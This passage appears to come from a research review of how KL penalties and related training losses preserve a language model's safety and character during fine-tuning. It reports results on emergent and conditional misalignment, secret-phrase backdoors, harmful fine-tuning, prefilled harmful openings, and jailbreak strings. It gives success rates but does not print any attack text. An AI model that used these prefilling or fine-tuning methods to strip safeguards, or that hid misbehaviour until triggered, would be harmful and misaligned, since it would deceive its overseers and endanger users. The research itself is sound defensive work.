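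The method in the last row of the table is close to the extension proposed in the previous section, which applies the penalty to states that the agent doesn't visit. Training a model to imitate answers sampled from the reference lowers KL(π0‖π) on those prompts. With only 5% of such data, general misconduct fell from 18.8% to 2.4% with no loss of learning. In the larger model it fell from 30.3% to 5.1%, and learning fell only slightly. The improvement came from the training data, which extended the reference's behaviour to more prompts. Using the same prompts with answers from a different well-behaved model would show whether any harmless data helps as much. Kaczér and colleagues' randomly chosen interleaving examples are close to this comparison, though their prompts didn't necessarily match. Those examples reduced general misconduct to 2.2%, so the original model's own answers had no clear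 advantage over other harmless answers.

The KL penalty does keep general answers coherent, but how much it hinders learning depends on how far the new task departs from the model's existing behaviour. In one exercise, Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, for instance by swapping plus and times. The model got 30% to 38% of these problems right with ordinary fine-tuning, but 0% to 1% with the penalty, no better than before training. Yet on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

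They also tried reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1. With the persona vector at the strength used in the main comparison, it was 38%. They didn't measure general conduct in this experiment, so the results show how much the penalty lowers accuracy but not whether it protects general conduct.

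A low rate of misbehaviour on general questions may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common interventions can hide the bad behaviour until something in the prompt resembles the training context. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues made inoculated models misbehave broadly again by adding back the inoculation prompt, or even a paraphrase of it.

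*Conditional misalignment* does not test KL penalties because developers don't commonly use them for this purpose. A suitable test would train a model on bad legal advice with the penalty, then ask it about everyday matters in the middle of a legal consultation. The original model and one trained without the penalty should answer the same prompts, since some contexts may lead any model to answer badly.

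### Divergence and the loss of old skills

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge and programming. Among models that were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

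A model's divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted how much it forgot. A curve based on KL(π0‖π) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image task, where the other direction, KL(π‖π0), explained 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues say that no other measure came close to KL(π0‖π), but a three-point gap is weak evidence about which direction a penalty should use. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

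In the image task, the researchers took a small network that had learned to classify clothes and digits and trained it to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so an image could have several correct labels. As a control, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs and used them for supervised training. This network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the training method.

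Shenfeld and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their reinforcement learning, so their result is not evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting. They attribute the result to the model learning from answers it already tends to give. They prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, training reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. Under those conditions, an officer rewarded equally for every kind of refusal would keep its old proportions of polite, curt and joking refusals, even without a penalty.

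Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty's contribution by training Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. Both settings gave a similar balance between new learning and forgetting, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models given supervised training also forgot much less when they generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers, not the penalty, accounts for most of the difference.

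The comparison uses only one penalty weight, though, and reinforcement learning caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to prevent. It might matter more when the reward works against the old behaviour, as a bribe does. One could test this by training on such a reward at several penalty weights, using fresh answers from the model in every run.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that a KL penalty in the loss has only a modest effect. It instead proposes a reward for retention, which can rank two equally correct answers by how much forgetting each reflects.

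*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an old task by the divergence between the two policies on that task's prompts, so a penalty on the new task's prompts prevents forgetting only if they are similar enough to the old ones. For example, if an officer is retrained to arrange work shifts, a penalty on its schedules doesn't measure how it now responds to bribes.

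### Keeping a skill and keeping a character

Most of these tests measure what a model can do, whereas a disposition concerns what it tends to do. An officer that has started to take bribes may still answer every question about anti-corruption law correctly. Its general knowledge score wouldn't change, so a measure of forgetting based on such scores would be close to zero. Apart from a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets, but their main measure averages these with the ability tests, so stable scores elsewhere could hide a loss of safety.

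*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring character. The researchers fine-tuned models on school mathematics with many settings, then scored the models' answers for safety and helpfulness. Both scores fell as the divergence from the starting model grew, though less in larger models. In most runs, the divergence was at most 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 100-token answer.

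This association doesn't show that a penalty would have preserved the scores. More aggressive training could increase the divergence and separately damage conduct. A developer could test the penalty's effect by changing only β and keeping the training data, number of steps and learning rate fixed.

A model can regain one aspect of good conduct without fully regaining another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. It then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty as the model answered. One version of this adjustment raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above the original, but 24.2% of the model's general answers were still misaligned,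 which a developer who tested only honesty would have missed.

### Protecting the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the disposition to refuse harmful requests depended heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made the base model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%.

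The reverse also worked. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. They suggest that training rarely reaches these states because the model almost always opens with a refusal, so it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

Later fine-tuning can undo this kind of safety quickly. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a training loss that resists change more strongly there. Let r be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. Their loss multiplies the ordinary update for that token by

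2 / (1 + r^β)

where β can differ for each position in the answer. At the start of training r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.02 with β = 2 but still 0.89 with β = 0.1. The multiplier never becomes negative, so it slows a change without reversing it, whereas an ordinary KL penalty can pull the model back. Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from a KL-penalised objective with a separate weight for each position.

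The table compares using the same strength β at every token position with using β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Two columns give the share of harmful answers after training on harmful data. For the second of these, the model was trained to misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared, and the test included that phrase. The last two columns show how well the model learned harmless tasks in separate runs.

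| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples (%) | Secret phrase (%) | Summarising score | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9 | 90.9 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| β = 0.1 throughout | 86.2 | 74.4 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 7.2 | 24.3 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| β = 2 throughout | 0.5 | 1.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Strong at the start, weak later | 4.6 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

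All the penalised runs used the same reference, training examples and form of penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty's position. A strong penalty throughout was safest, but the model learned almost no mathematics. Concentrating the penalty at the start gave most of the protection while limiting the learning of mathematics much less.

The runs on harmless tasks give more direct evidence about unfamiliar prompts, because the penalty was applied only on those tasks. After ordinary training on summaries, the model answered 23.4% of harmful requests harmfully. With the position-weighted penalty, the rate was 3.2%. The rate was almost as low, at 3.9%, with the weak penalty throughout, even though that penalty barely restrains the model.

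One possible reason is that the penalised runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage from the summarising data occurred in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested this gradual start and attribute most of the safety gain to the loss itself. For harmless data, the relevant comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning that uses the same gradual start.

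*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) follows up this idea by selecting tokens by identity rather than position. It compares a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions and picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. This could help when a refusal comes later in an answer. Neither approach suits every disposition, because although a refusal may depend on a few words, a gentle or humorous character shows throughout a conversation. Protecting only the opening would miss most of it.

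### Hostile prompts, long conversations and later training

Changing the training data can make a disposition harder to override with a prompt. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, plus ordinary ones to keep the model useful. When they again supplied the start of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in only 2.8% to 4.5% of cases. The success rate of automatically generated strings designed to break the model's safeguards fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another.

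The recovery examples probably caused most of this effect, because the training had no KL penalty. Comparing this model with one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals would show how much the unusual harmful openings contributed.

Maiya and colleagues found that their character-trained models kept their personas better under adversarial prompts than models that got a persona from a system prompt or from adjustments to their internal activity. This supports training a character into the weights, but the comparison didn't test whether penalising a model for moving away from its character-trained version preserves the character during further training. To test this, a developer could fine-tune a character-trained model on an unrelated task, with and without the penalty, and repeat the adversarial prompts on both versions. Running the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning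 would show how much resistance it had to begin with.

In a long conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so a model's character can also change gradually. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions and Qi and colleagues' harmful requests don't measure this change. The reference model can pick up a bad habit from the transcript too, as it did with silence in Cohen and colleagues' teaching experiment. A test of long conversations should therefore give the same transcripts to the trained model and the reference model. If both lose their character, the problem lies in the reference model, but if only the trained model does, the penalty has failed to preserve the reference model's character.

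A penalty's protection may also end once a developer removes it. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that even a little further training without the KL penalty brings back the broad misalignment. This suggests that the penalty had suppressed the behaviour without making the network resistant to it. The control is to give the original model the same unpenalised training. If the original model becomes misaligned just as quickly, the earlier penalty has left no lasting protection. If it takes longer, the earlier training has left the penalised network more vulnerable.

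Qi and colleagues' recovery examples gave somewhat more durable results. When the researchers later fine-tuned the model trained on these examples on harmless tasks, it lost less of its safety than the original model did. Harmful fine-tuning could still make it unsafe, though often less so than the original.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken a trait that earlier training strengthened, as happened with honesty in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. To test whether a penalty could prevent this, one could repeat the reinforcement learning from the more honest checkpoint, once with no penalty and once with a penalty for diverging from that checkpoint. A third run, with a penalty for diverging from the original, less honest model, would show whether the choice of reference mattered.
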